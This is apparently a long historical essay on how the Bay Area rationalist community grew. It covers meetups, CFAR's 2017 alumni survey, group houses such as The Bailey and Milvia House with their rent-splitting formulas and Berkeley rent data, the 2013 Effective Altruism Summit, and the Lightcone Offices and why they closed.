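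Visitors to New York had been coming back with glowing accounts of the group there. It began in April 2009, when Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-writer on Overcoming Bias, organised a meetup while in the city for a conference. About fifteen people came. Murray, who lived in New York at the time, then promised to be at a particular place twice a month for at least two hours, whether or not anyone else turned up. Enough people liked him that others came too. After he left for California in April 2010 to run the fellows programme, a member who posted as Cosmos took over. The group began to meet weekly and moved from a noisy diner to a private home. Members set themselves goals and reported on them the following week. They greeted each other with hugs, which Cosmos considered surprisingly important, and went camping and dancing together. Nearly all the group's growth came from members bringing friends.

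Sloan copied the New York group's weekly schedule, which was the easiest part to copy. The two new weekly meetups, in Berkeley and Mountain View, were dinners. Divia Melwani, who hosted the Mountain View one with Shannon Friedman, had recently spent an extended period with the New York group. The official meetup, for newcomers and guests, remained on one Saturday a month. Sloan hoped that people would feel less pressure to attend every dinner and that fewer would come to each. A commenter pointed out that if there is always another dinner next week, nobody has a particular reason to come to this one, and people may stop coming altogether. The commenter suggested giving each evening a simple theme or an icebreaker, and another commenter had heard that the Mountain View hosts were already planning to try some.

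New York was then the more admired group, and it was also trying to attract people. Cosmos advised readers who had to move for any reason to go where other rationalists lived, and he recommended New York for its varied jobs and good subway. He wanted members to share housing there, and pointed to the visiting fellows as an example of how it could work. New York had the stronger social life that spring, while the Bay Area had an institute with rooms for volunteers and occasional jobs. Murray had already chosen the Bay Area and moved, so New York had lost its first organiser. Groups elsewhere would later complain of similar losses.

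### Spare rooms and group houses

By 2012 private residents were giving visitors some of the help that the institute had provided on Benton Street. Friedman, who had moved to Berkeley, wrote a post offering women in the community her spare room for up to a week. The organiser from Fort Collins who visited for four days that summer had answered this post. The two talked over Skype first, and Friedman then arranged introductions to people from the institute and CFAR, whom her guest wanted to meet. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician, gave up his studio for the visitor to sleep in.

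She went home to Colorado afterwards, but by then she and the organiser of the Berkeley meetup were writing partners. A visit could evidently connect someone to the network even if they didn't move. The institute had only provided a short meeting with its director.

Residents' group houses eventually let people skip most of the stages. One person, in an account given during the Covid-19 pandemic, described moving straight from college with no job arranged. This person did not work in technology and knew only a couple of people in the area, neither of them well, but moved solely for the community. Rationalist friends from college had already left for the Bay Area, and this person had missed them for two years without daring to write to them. The alternative was to work in a new city and live alone.

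This mover had hardly taken part online. They lived with people from the LessWrong team before they dared to post on the site, and even with a housemate sitting beside them for encouragement, they cried for an hour before they could do it. Having to start with public comments would have kept this person out, much as the worry about talent had nearly kept out Muehlhauser and the Swedish programmer. Renting a room in the group house took the place of applying, and someone who knew almost nobody could do it.

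The mover was replying to a reader who had considered moving and decided against it. This reader was building a career in science, expected to find clever colleagues anywhere, and got enough from the website. The Bay Area's housing costs, fires and surplus of men were also reasons to stay away. Readers who got what they wanted from LessWrong without leaving home probably far outnumber those who moved. The mover fairly pointed out that people the community has helped are much more likely to join discussions like this one.

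### CFAR's survey of its alumni

After 2012, some readers also moved to the Bay Area after attending a CFAR workshop, where they spent a few days with staff and other participants. The only figures on how many moved come from CFAR itself. CFAR (2017) surveyed everyone who had attended one of its programmes, first in May 2016 and again with a revised questionnaire in June 2017. By then it had 894 alumni, and roughly half of them did not respond.

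Staff read the answers and decided whether each person had an "increase in expected impact". To qualify, a person had to be on a path that CFAR considered high-impact and substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had to have played a significant role in the change. Donors could qualify by giving $5,000 to charities that CFAR considered effective, or by planning to give 5% of their income, as long as this was well beyond what they would otherwise have given. Future impact also counted if the person was taking concrete steps towards it. Staff put 159 people in this group, relying on conversations as well as the survey for a few of them. In this group, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the others.

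These percentages suggest that CFAR had drawn perhaps 65 people to the region by the middle of 2017, or about 7% of its alumni, plus any movers who didn't answer the survey. That seems a lot for a series of short workshops. If 29% holds for all 159, about 46 of them moved. Around 450 alumni answered the survey, and 7% of the remaining 290 or so is about 20. By the same estimate, staff judged that about 70% of the movers had increased their expected impact, compared with about 30% of the other respondents.

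Part of this gap comes from the definitions. CFAR counted work at MIRI or at CFAR itself as impact, and both were in Berkeley. Someone who attended a workshop and then moved to Berkeley to work for the organisers would be counted both as having moved and as having more impact, because of the same job. The 159 included 15 people who had worked at or collaborated with MIRI, and 13 who had worked with CFAR or two related summer programmes.

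Even if all 28 of these people had moved because of CFAR, which is unlikely since some of them collaborated at a distance, about 18 movers would remain among the other 131 people. That is 14%, still twice the figure for the other alumni. But a further 19 people had worked for organisations concerned with AI or effective altruism, such as GiveWell and OpenAI in San Francisco. If all of them had moved too, the 47 job-holders would account for all of the estimated 46 movers. The number of movers who held such jobs must lie between these two cases, because the second category also included DeepMind, which was in London.

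The two questions also overlapped because alumni counted as movers only if they credited CFAR with the move, and as having more impact only if CFAR had played a significant role in the increase. A grateful participant would tend to say yes to both, while a less grateful one might have made the same move for the same job and credited neither to a workshop. Short answers may have widened the gap further. Staff put about a quarter of the respondents in the low-impact group only because they had written too little to judge, and people who hurry through a questionnaire may also leave out why they moved.

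CFAR warned that the most enthusiastic participants might have been more likely to move and do important work anyway, and its interviews support this. Staff profiled 22 of the alumni they rated most highly. All 12 who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they attended, and it had already been a major focus for 8 of them. Most of the 22 had seemed promising to staff when they first arrived.

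A workshop could still be decisive for someone who was already committed. Benja Fallenstein, the Vienna student who became one of the institute's research associates in 2012, had collaborated with MIRI from Austria, and MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time. She was very reluctant, for reasons she found hard to put into words. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a CFAR staff member and worked out why leaving her doctorate felt so bad. She decided that the drawbacks could be fixed and made plans to join MIRI. She became its first major research hire after it turned to technical work. MIRI already wanted her and she already knew the research, so the conversation explains her decision to go but little of her ability.

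## How the group houses worked

Most rationalist group houses were ordinary rented houses. By 2017 a typical one in Berkeley or Oakland had three to five residents in their twenties or early thirties. Each had their own bedroom or shared one with a partner.

Renting suited people who didn't expect to stay long. Some were in the city for a few months to study or work, and some wanted company until they found a partner. Others couldn't afford to live alone and preferred to share with rationalists. Buying was also much harder. One community member who tried to buy a group house with a friend learned that two unmarried owners needed a good contract and a competent lawyer. They nearly made an offer on a couple of houses, but then the friend took a job in another city.

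### Tortuga

Tortuga, which hosted the South Bay's weekly meetup, was unusual because its residents had bought their buildings. According to the Mountain View Voice, the Google engineer Patri Friedman and a group of others bought two four-flat buildings in Mountain View. The newspaper calls it co-housing, which usually means that each household has its own home and shares some space with its neighbours.

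Tortuga was older than LessWrong, so Friedman can't have set it up for the blog's readers. Reason's *20,000 Nations Above the Sea* describes him as already living in a "mini-commune" in Mountain View while he worked at Google. He left Google in 2008 to start the Seasteading Institute, which aimed to build self-governing communities on platforms at sea. Peter Thiel gave it half a million dollars, twice what he gave the Singularity Institute in the year before February 2011. The two institutes evidently had some friends in common too.

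Friedman's wife, Shannon, was already hosting LessWrong readers at Tortuga before the weekly dinners began. The notice for the *South Bay Less Wrong Meetup Saturday Feb 26th* (2011) described a party with many small conversations, where bringing food was optional. For the Thursday dinners, she and her co-host asked guests to come ready to admit something they were consistently irrational about, and encouraged them to bring paleo food, which excludes grains and other products of farming.

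Guests at Tortuga had to request an invitation through an online group, but anyone could walk into the Starbucks where the Berkeley readers met.

### Getting a lease in Berkeley

Berkeley's early group houses were rented, and landlords had plenty of applicants. *Tips for Starting Group Houses*, probably written around 2012 by one of the founders of a house called Zendo, describes how to beat other applicants. The founder had set up alerts on PadMapper, a site that maps rental adverts, and phoned within an hour of the house's advert appearing. At the viewing, someone else offered the property manager a down payment on the spot. The founder handed over a thick stack of paperwork, including the group's credit reports, and was fairly sure that this won them the house. The rooms cost $200 to $300 less than those in similar places nearby.

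With this method, people had to form a group, agree on an area and a price, and fill in their forms before they had a house to look at. This would have been difficult for someone who had just arrived and knew nobody, so taking over a room in an existing house would have been easier.

The founder thought most attempts to start shared households failed because the members wanted different things without realising it. If one person wants a pretty house and another a cheap one, each will keep vetoing the other's choices. The founder advised groups to agree in advance on whatever they cared about, even something as small as never having dirty dishes in the sink. At Zendo, the founder asked for a cleaner, a hot tub and a kitchen stocked for the paleo diet, and got all three.

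The hot tub cost considerably more than the estimate, even though the estimate had included a margin for surprises. The founder checked that the others would accept the higher price and asked for the most they were willing to spend. The final bill was below that limit. For other purchases, the founder suggested letting people contribute whatever the item was worth to them, since requiring equal shares lets the least interested person block the purchase.

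A commenter replied that agreeing on everything beforehand wasn't enough, because somebody would eventually break the agreement or interpret it differently, and the house would need a procedure for that.

### Dividing the rent

Milvia House, another early Berkeley house, used a spreadsheet to account for differences in bedroom size and for couples using the kitchen and bathroom more than single people. A former resident described the spreadsheet in August 2013 in *Rationalist households*, a LessWrong thread in which London readers planning a shared house asked for advice.

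The residents first decided what proportion of the total rent paid for the common rooms. They divided that part according to the number of people in each bedroom, and the rest according to floor area. They could then adjust individual rents by hand. In symbols, the description amounts to something like this:

rent for a room = R × [(1 − c) × a/A + c × n/N] + adjustment

Here R is the rent for the house and c is the proportion assigned to common space. The room has area a, the bedrooms have total area A, and n of the house's N residents sleep in the room. The adjustments have to add up to zero.

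In a hypothetical house that costs $4,000 a month, 30% of the cost is assigned to common space. Three single people have rooms of 120 square feet each, and a couple has one of 200. Each of the five residents pays $240 for the common space, and the bedrooms account for the other $2,800, or $5 a square foot. A single person therefore pays $840. The couple pays $1,480, or $740 each, so each of them pays less than a single person even though they have the biggest room. If one of the single residents collects the rent and bills in return for $80 off, and the other four people each pay $20 more, that resident pays $760.

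The adjustments could also settle who got which room. If two people wanted the same one, they could bid for it, and the others would pay less as a result.

The former resident believed every house needed at least one "hero" to find the place, collect the money, hire a cleaner and call meetings, and that this person should pay less rent. Another contributor had managed without one. A third proposed giving the job to whoever paid the most, because that person had the largest stake in the house. This is less convincing, since that person may well have the least time to do it.

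### Chores and meetings

Most of the other advice in the London thread came from people who didn't say they had lived in Berkeley, but it covers problems that any shared house would have. The commenter who gave the most detailed advice thought that coordination became difficult once a household had more than three people, and that most disputes were about cleanliness. Hiring a cleaner removed much of the resentment. The same commenter advised writing down every agreement with a date for renegotiating it, and holding a monthly meeting where people could raise complaints before they became serious. Another commenter thought the house should meet at least once a fortnight.

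Another person thought a house could grow to about twelve people with a chore rota, if residents felt free to ask each other to do a chore together. One group of residents had written a web application for trading chores in a market, so that people could take on the jobs they disliked least, and had used it happily for about seven months.

The contributor who gave a detailed account also said that some of their best domestic relationships had been with near-strangers who lived together purely for convenience. Friends often expect each other to do the washing-up out of friendship, and feel betrayed when it doesn't get done. Rationalist houses were especially prone to this problem because people usually lived there to be with friends. Formal rules eased some of the strain on these friendships, which may be why people who disliked bureaucracy elsewhere put up with spreadsheets and minutes at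 home.

### The Bailey and Ward Street

The best documented house, The Bailey, on Ward Street in Berkeley, came later. In about 2015 Katja Grace, a researcher who studied forecasts about AI, made a list of people she particularly wanted to live with and invited them to start a house. They founded The Bailey after some complicated experiments in matching people up.

Grace's experiences of shared houses had been mixed before she moved to the Bay Area. She thought rationalist houses suited her better because their members came from a social scene whose people tended to be interesting, and odd in ways compatible with her own oddness. At The Bailey there was always someone to talk to, whether about gossip, AI or current plans for improving the world. Busy residents stopped to eat together, sometimes an elaborate home-cooked meal and sometimes MealSquares, a packaged food meant to be nutritionally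 complete. The house had a dog, many whiteboards and an internal currency that Grace found confusing.

Her ideal was a group of private homes for people who got on well, built around a central place where they could go for company. One person could mow all the lawns, and one very good washing machine could replace five bad ones. By July 2017, four rationalist houses were clustered on Ward Street, and she tried to turn them into a neighbourhood.

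Four more houses had come up for rent, all owned by one landlord whom the existing tenants had found fairly reasonable. Three adjoined the cluster and the fourth was a few blocks away. The houses were old, and the largest, with seven or eight bedrooms, did not yet have a price. Together the four had 19 or 20 rooms, enough for about one in twenty people in the local community if it then had around 400 members.

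Grace invited people to apply either as a complete household or as individuals whom she could match with others. Slate Star Codex, a popular blog that many rationalists read, repeated the offer and opened it to any interested reader. Grace had founded The Bailey with people she already knew, but to fill four houses quickly she needed strangers, and she relied on the blog to attract people who would fit in. The blog's author warned that some people had found the local community life-changing, while others had found it disappointing or hard to get into. He thought that living on the street might make getting in easier, but he couldn't guarantee it.

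There is no public list of who took the rooms, so it isn't clear how well this worked.

### What a room cost

The five-bedroom house on offer in 2017 cost about $5,500 a month, or $1,100 a room. The four-bedroom house cost $4,200, or $1,050 a room, and the three-bedroom house cost $3,100, or about $1,033 a room. Bills were presumably extra. *Market Medians* (Brown, Bursell and Fabish, 2021), a report to Berkeley's rent board, gives a median rent of $2,027 a month for one-bedroom flats newly let in 2017. Someone who took a room instead would have saved between $11,000 and $12,000 a year in rent.

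Part of this saving came from the landlord charging a low rent. The median rent for a three-bedroom home was $3,900, and the one near Ward Street was about a fifth cheaper. However, it was also old, and the official figures cover only homes under rent control. The following table leaves out such bargains and compares the median rent for a one-bedroom flat with a third of the median rent for a three-bedroom home.

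| Year | One-bedroom flat | Three-bedroom home | One room in it | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,225 | $2,395 | $798 | $427 |
| 2013 | $1,460 | $2,895 | $965 | $495 |
| 2017 | $2,027 | $3,900 | $1,300 | $727 |
| 2020 | $2,085 | $3,850 | $1,283 | $802 |

Sharing cut the rent by a little over a third in each of these years, but because rents rose so much, the saving in dollars nearly doubled. The reader who budgeted for life on an institute salary allowed $1,500 for a one-bedroom flat, which left $900 to spare. That estimate was somewhat high, since the median in 2012 was $1,325. A room in a median three-bedroom home cost $865 that year and would have left about $1,535, which was a strong reason to have housemates of some kind.

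In 2020 a resident estimated that housing in a Berkeley group house cost about $12,000 a year. The median one-bedroom flat cost $25,020. The resident was arguing against moving to Berlin, and pointed out that people who already paid so little for housing couldn't save much by going somewhere with lower rents, while a programmer who moved might lose most of their salary.

Larger houses didn't necessarily save people more money. In 2025, the median rent worked out at $1,535 a room in a two-bedroom home, $1,365 in a three-bedroom, about $1,420 in a four-bedroom and about $1,400 in a five-bedroom (Williams and Eberhart 2026, *Market Medians*). The figures for four and five bedrooms rest on only 59 and 21 new tenancies respectively, and the Berkeley Rent Board says on its *Data & Reports* page that it is checking the 2025 data for errors. If the pattern is right, people who wanted to save money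 could have stopped at two housemates, so those who chose a house of eight presumably wanted the company. One contributor to the London thread thought a household of three or fewer might not be especially interesting to live in, and that its members would drift off to do things on their own.

People could save more by sharing a bedroom. In an undated advert for a house near Ashby station in south Berkeley, a resident called Elizabeth listed 16 people in eight bedrooms, with two kitchens and a café downstairs. Rent was between $500 and $1,600 depending on the type of room, plus about $150 for bills and house expenses, so the cheapest place cost about $650 in total. She was looking for someone who wouldn't mind a pet slime mould and would trade their knowledge of biology for knowledge of mathematics, machine learning or rationality.

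Rent control also gave residents a reason to stay. Berkeley limits annual rent increases for existing tenants in rent-controlled homes, but landlords can charge the market rate when a new tenancy starts. In 2025 the median rent ceiling for a four-bedroom home rented out between 2011 and 2015 was $3,645, 36% below the price of a new tenancy. Residents who kept a lease from that period could have been paying about $900 a room. How much this helped a house whose members kept changing depends on when the law treats the old tenancy as over.

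### Visitors, dinners and parties

The houses also hosted visitors to the community. The *Berkeley visit report* describes a 2012 trip by two visitors from Colorado. The organiser of the Berkeley meetup shared his groceries with them and helped them find their way to a party in San Francisco. The household near Ashby took both short-term and long-term residents, and held potluck dinners, study groups and events advertised as "random rituals". Its members also ran clubs in which people reported to each other on their goals.

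By 2025 visitors had a more orderly way to find a room. They could fill in one online form, which a volunteer passed on to the managers of Berkeley group houses, and any manager with a room free on the visitor's dates could reply. People could look for longer stays on a Facebook housing board.

Some residents took in people who were in trouble. One Bay Area house offered a couch, food and a few months to recover to people who had lost a job or needed to get away from an abusive home. At least four people left much better off. The hosts had only one couch, so with a benefactor's help they set up an entire house for the same purpose, called Decision Tree, with subsidised rent and staff to help residents get on their feet. The house went badly. Each guest on the couch had lived among several people who were coping well, but almost everyone in the new house was in difficulty, and those who recovered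 fastest left first. Some of the others couldn't afford to live anywhere else, even when they got on badly with their housemates.

Social life in private homes was pleasant for people who were invited. Newcomers often weren't, because hosts tended to invite people they already knew and trusted, according to *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (an account of a community space in Berkeley).

### How many people lived this way

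The best estimate of the community's size comes from a count of its group houses. In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (November 2020), mingyuan, who worked at MIRI, recalled about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco before the pandemic. Mingyuan assumed that each housed five people and that about half the community lived in such houses. That gives 190 residents and a community of 380, but mingyuan thought this was probably low and published the figure as "at least 400".

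Both assumptions matter a good deal:

| People per house | If 40% live in group houses | If 50% do | If 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 380 | 304 | 253 |
| 5 | 475 | 380 | 317 |
| 6 | 570 | 456 | 380 |

The count of houses could also be wrong. On the original assumptions, every house that mingyuan forgot would add ten people to the total.

Ticket sales for the 2019 winter solstice, the community's annual ceremony of songs and speeches, help to check the estimates of how many rationalists lived in the area. The organisers sold nearly 300 tickets. If there were only 253 rationalists, a substantial number of the tickets must have gone to guests from outside. If there were 304, practically all of them would have had to go. With 380, about four in five would have gone, which is still very high for any social group, and even with 570, more than half would have. Some tickets must have gone to visitors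 and to partners with no other connection to the community, but the sales fit a number above 400 better than one below it. Open parties and meetups usually drew about 150 people, and not the same people each time.

The proportion living in group houses is the weakest part of the estimate, because people's impressions depend heavily on whom they know. In 2017 one Bay Area resident was astonished to read that rationalists liked to live together. This person knew quite a few, and only two of them shared a home, with housemates they had picked for other reasons. Another resident replied that a large part of their circle lived in group houses. Someone whose friends all lived in group houses would easily overestimate the proportion and so underestimate the total.

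By mid-2017, about 65 people had moved to the region because of CFAR. If they stayed and joined in, and the total was about 400, they would have made up about a sixth of it.

### Buildings for families

Group houses became less convenient when the residents had children. Alicorn (2017), in *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe*, described living in a four-bedroom house that would have no spare rooms if the family grew to three children. Housemates were very useful to a parent who wanted to eat without interruption. But some of the friends Alicorn wanted nearby didn't want to live with a toddler, and a friend who lived ten minutes away by car was too far away to help with a problem that took two minutes.

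The proposed solution was a baugruppe, a German term for a group that plans and builds its own block of homes. Alicorn imagined buildings for ten to twenty adults, one in the East Bay and one in the South Bay. Families would have private space, and children could move easily between homes or sleep in a shared children's flat. Rents would have to suit both Google engineers and people with almost no income. The residents would also need rules for vetting newcomers, but a resident's brother shouldn't need a dozen people's permission to sleep on the couch.

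Dozens of readers said they were interested. Many added that they lived on another continent, wouldn't move to the Bay Area, or might be ready in five years, and at least one didn't want to be around children. A commenter who had read a guide to founding communities warned that people's enthusiasm usually fades when they have to put down a lot of money.

A reader who had tried to build a co-housing community described four options. Residents could buy separate flats, but then they couldn't control who bought the next one, and investors sometimes bought flats in such places and rented them to anybody. They could form a co-operative and hold shares in it, but very few banks outside New York lend money for that. They could look for a row of houses for sale together, but finding one in a big city takes a lot of luck. Or a rich benefactor could buy a building and rent it to them, but then they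 would never own any of it.

This reader also believed that the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination in the United States, made it illegal to reserve homes for rationalists. Another commenter answered that the law forbids refusing people because they belong to a protected class, such as a race, and that people who don't read LessWrong aren't a protected class. That is a fair reading of the law, but a third commenter suggested paying a lawyer. This was wise because white homeowners had spent decades looking for ways around the same law, and the courts had already seen most of these workarounds.

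The mixed incomes were probably a bigger problem. Alicorn's household could ignore a prospective housemate's finances because Alicorn's spouse could pay for the house alone. In a building of twenty adults, several people would have to be that generous, and the guide to founding communities advised against it. If rich members subsidise poor ones and then lose a vote on something they care about, conflict is likely.

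Another commenter worried about sexual abuse, because parents who live communally trust more adults with their children. Others thought the commenter's statistics exaggerated the danger. One reader who took the warning seriously thought living in a community was no worse than having ordinary neighbours, as long as each family had a door it could close. The same reader added that a shared interest in LessWrong was no reason to leave a child with somebody.

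Tenants could get some of the benefits of purpose-built group housing without building anything. At Godric's Hollow, a block of four flats, rationalists took over one flat after another until they had them all. It helped that the landlord knew some of them and was a fan of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky had published online. Other landlords may also prefer the friends of good tenants, who are likely to pay reliably and have an extra reason to stay. The residents of another house, Event Horizon, were expanding in the same way. Ward Street was a larger version, with one landlord and several houses.

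A family could also buy a big house and rent out the spare rooms. One couple in the Boston area bought a house with six bedrooms and at first used two of them. None of their housemates would have wanted to own a share, because they didn't know how long they would stay. The building already contained two flats, so the couple could rent out either one separately if they tired of having housemates. According to *Shared House Setup*, the housemates had no duties towards the couple's children and could say no when the children asked them to play.

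### San Francisco's other communal houses

Many other groups in the region lived in much the same way. *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (Ruiz and You, 2024) describes a San Francisco scene that tracked about 50 houses in a shared spreadsheet. High rents encouraged sharing, and the city had plenty of Victorian houses with many bedrooms. Haight St. Commons, a separate network, linked more than two dozen communities in San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland, and let people apply to any of them with a single form. By comparison, the 38 rationalist houses that mingyuan counted look like a lot for a community of several hundred people, although the dates differ and each list is probably incomplete.

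The houses were run much like Milvia House. Residents held meetings with minutes, and some awarded points for chores and displayed them on a leaderboard. Some groups chose housemates more strictly than Grace had. A candidate there would sublet a room for up to a few months, and then the residents voted on whether to offer a permanent place.

The groups differed in what they wanted from living together. Several drew their principles from Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. At Treehouse, six adults and three children shared a home set up for people raising foster children together. Better-off members paid part of the others' rent. Alicorn hoped for this kind of subsidy, but Treehouse's members were already committed to it for political reasons.

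Other houses existed to help their residents start companies. In 2013 Marie Claire described such houses in Silicon Valley, where ambitious people between their late teens and mid-thirties, until recently almost all of them men, lived with possible business partners. A decade later some of these houses had become far more comfortable. HF0, which occupied a former archbishop's mansion in San Francisco, gave founders three-month residencies so that they could do almost nothing but work, and one of HF0's founders called it a "monastery of code". HF0 required applicants to have something to build, whereas Grace, when she was filling the houses on Ward Street, asked people whether they already had housemates in mind.

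## How living close together produced organisations and shared offices

Some residents of rationalist houses worked for MIRI, CFAR or a related group, and their housemates heard about the work at home. LessWrong's page on the region quotes a 2018 post by mingyuan, who argued that moving to the Bay Area was one of the best things a person could do about existential risk. Newcomers could work for organisations that shared their aims, and could find collaborators for new projects among hundreds of like-minded people.

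Two years later, in *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan supported the argument with examples, mostly of people who had met socially and later worked together.

### The friendship behind LessWrong 2.0

By the mid-2010s LessWrong was in decline, and many of its best writers had left for their own blogs. Oliver Habryka led a small team at CFAR that rebuilt the site as LessWrong 2.0, which opened in 2017. The team later became Lightcone Infrastructure, a separate non-profit.

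Habryka traced the project to his friendship with Vaniver, a LessWrong contributor who worked on it with him. He thought he would very probably never have begun it if they had not met through friends. According to mingyuan, Habryka had first come to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there. The same was probably true of Vaniver, though mingyuan put a question mark after the name. If so, MIRI and CFAR had drawn both of the people who started the new organisation to the area.

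Habryka is the best source on why he began, but he can't know whether someone else would have revived the site a year later. mingyuan suspected that other projects had begun in similar ways but felt confident telling only this story. Nobody has listed the cases where friends planned a project and dropped it after a few meetings.

The new site also made it less important to live nearby. Someone quoted on LessWrong's page on the Bay Area complained that in-person discussions, for instance at CFAR workshops, had "far outstripped the pace of what's publicly available" on blogs. This was a serious problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Habryka's team estimated that in 2017 it took more than 200 hours to learn enough from public material to contribute to the field, if it was possible at all. The team started the AI Alignment Forum, a sister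 site for researchers, and by 2020 estimated that it took 20 to 30 hours.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. He had earlier helped to run a student group in Berkeley with Habryka.

### Changing jobs without moving house

By November 2020, Habryka and mingyuan had each worked for four rationalist or effective altruist organisations, though not the same four. mingyuan believed they could change jobs so often only because so many rationalists lived in the area. In most cities, someone who left a small AI safety organisation would have had to move to find another.

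The two of them were unusually involved in the community, so four employers was probably well above average. Some of the organisations were also closely tied. MIRI and CFAR shared Anna Salamon, and LessWrong relied on CFAR for much of its administration, so moving from one to another may sometimes not have felt much like changing employers.

Housemates helped spread information about who might suit which job. When MIRI was considering leaving California, mingyuan, who worked there, went through every rationalist the household could think of and discussed with housemates who might follow. They could do this at home because together they knew much of the community. Several people had also tried, for fun, to draw all the social and professional ties between its members, and the result was always a single connected network. This means that a chain of acquaintances linked everyone, though the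 chains could have been long.

People who tried something new also had less to lose if it failed. Adam Scholl, whom mingyuan quotes, pointed out that the Bay Area had many well-paid jobs, especially for programmers, so people could leave an organisation without leaving their city and friends. mingyuan worried that in a rural area with nothing for rationalists except MIRI, people would find it frightening to join and more frightening to quit. Cheap rooms in group houses also made savings or a small grant last longer.

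Nearby funders offered small grants. In June 2015 Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, interviewed Ajeya Cotra, Davis Foote, Habryka and Shah, four members of Effective Altruists of Berkeley, about a $10,000 grant they had received to teach a class on effective altruism. The money would have rented one room in a shared Berkeley home for eight to ten months, so it was a cheap way to find out what the students could do. Cotra later joined Open Philanthropy and became known for her work on forecasting AI. The University of California deserves some of the credit, because it had brought students like these to Berkeley.

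### The 2013 summit in Oakland

Leverage Research, a non-profit that Geoff Anders ran, studied psychology and ways to improve the world. Its staff lived and worked in a group house in Oakland. In early summer 2013, it held the first Effective Altruism Summit there, a week-long gathering for a movement that was only a few years old.

Holly Morgan had helped start the effective altruism movement as a philosophy student in Oxford. On the first day, she wrote in *Effective Altruism Summit* that she was living in the house with 75 other effective altruists and was grateful that the hosts had a second house down the road for sleeping. She said she would have paid good money to come even if the hosts had shut everyone in and planned nothing.

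Eight organisations introduced themselves on the first day. MIRI, CFAR and Leverage were local, while Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, came from Oxford. The other three were The Life You Can Save, The High Impact Network and Effective Animal Activism. In the evening, the philosopher Peter Singer spoke over Skype and advised the guests to avoid infighting.

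CFAR taught some of its usual classes at the invitation of Anders, who had attended one of its workshops in July 2012 and liked it. In CFAR's *Helping Effective Altruists Be Even More Effective*, he said, without giving measurements, that many of its techniques could each make a person at least 10% more effective. He had met CFAR's staff as a student, and a year later he introduced them to the leaders of a movement that would become an important source of participants and donors. Leverage also contributed to a CFAR class on working out the goals behind one's habits.

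The guests talked late into the night. According to The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit*, Morgan had become nocturnal by the last day. She slept through every session, stayed up for the party and caught a flight at eight the next morning. Many people at professional conferences also value the evenings more than the talks, but here the guests spent their evenings in the same building and didn't have to go back to a hotel across town.

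In 2014 the organisers held two events, a bigger summit and a retreat. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* said the retreat would be more intimate and similar to the previous year's gathering. One person who had attended in 2013 recommended going even more highly than donating the ticket price to an effective charity. The 2013 and 2014 summits were the forerunners of EA Global, the movement's main conference series.

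It is harder to name an organisation that began in the Oakland house. 80,000 Hours moved its staff to the Bay Area in 2016 and returned to Britain in 2019, but the move came a full three years after the summit, and it had other reasons to go, such as being near donors and technology companies. The summit is better evidence that a household could bring most of a young movement together for a week without renting a conference centre.

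### Desks for a hundred people

Houses were less suitable for everyday work. MIRI and CFAR had shared a downtown office since 2013, and CFAR later bought a venue at Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, where people could attend workshops and sleep on site. People who worked alone or in tiny new groups still had to find their own desks.

In August 2021 Lightcone opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, effective altruism or rationality. It rented rooms from WeWork, a company that rents out furnished offices at short notice, and had the offices running within three weeks. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained how the offices had worked, and why they were closing them, in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

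Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000. Lightcone's own staff added about $75,000 a year, bringing the total to roughly $1.4 million a year. A little over a hundred people had more or less permanent access, so the cost per person was almost $14,000 a year, slightly more than a room in a Berkeley group house cost in 2020. Lightcone paid for this with donations. It estimated that the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because the team kept putting off a long lease while it looked for a permanent home. On that estimate, the extra rent came to about $280,000 a year.

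Members could bring guests, and between 500 and 600 people used the offices in all. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR AI, a research non-profit; Encultured, a young company; and AI Impacts, the forecasting group where Katja Grace, founder of The Bailey, worked. Others came for a couple of months as part of SERI MATS (now called MATS), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

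Lightcone admitted people whose work on existential risk its team respected, and people in good standing among effective altruists, such as those with major funding or widely read research. It turned away people it thought had broken important norms, for instance by lying or committing sexual assault, and people who would have put many others off working there. Pace said that good standing had mattered most in his decisions in the last year, though he increasingly doubted that the people who had it had done great work or cared about ethics.

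Admission to a group house worked differently, because people could get in if a housemate liked them, whether or not any funder had heard of them. Habryka admitted that he had felt strong pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices, had given in to it, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

The results disappointed Pace. He saw collaborations there produce few new projects, except between people who already had a long history together. He thought an office left out other parts of people's lives, such as socialising, and most members didn't seem to him to have great hopes for one another. There were exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and a few research teams. He had hoped that people would care enough about the place to write songs or stories about it, but decided soon after it opened that they wouldn't.

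This is some of the best evidence on how the community produced organisations, because it comes from someone who wanted the offices to succeed and watched them for a year and a half. Putting a hundred people with similar concerns in one building wasn't enough by itself. Habryka and Vaniver were friends before they worked together, and the new collaborations that Pace noticed were mostly between people who knew each other well. But eighteen months is a short time for strangers to become friends and then found something, so the offices might have produced more if they had stayed open.

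### Why the founders closed the offices

Pace announced the closure to members in January 2023, and the offices shut on 24 March. Some of his reasons were practical. Lightcone had bought an old hotel nearby, and he thought he needed to spend a fifth to half of his week in any space he ran to notice what was going wrong. An office was also hard to experiment with, since members mostly wanted a desk and to be left alone. He would have preferred to meet people at a four-day workshop and invest in a smaller number of them, instead of housing many for two and a half months.

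Habryka's main reason was that he was no longer sure that helping these people was good for the world. The offices made sense only if the wider community of effective altruists and AI safety researchers was roughly on track to solve important problems. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, had misused customers' money. Habryka said the collapse had greatly reduced his trust in the community, but he had already written down most of his worries in October.

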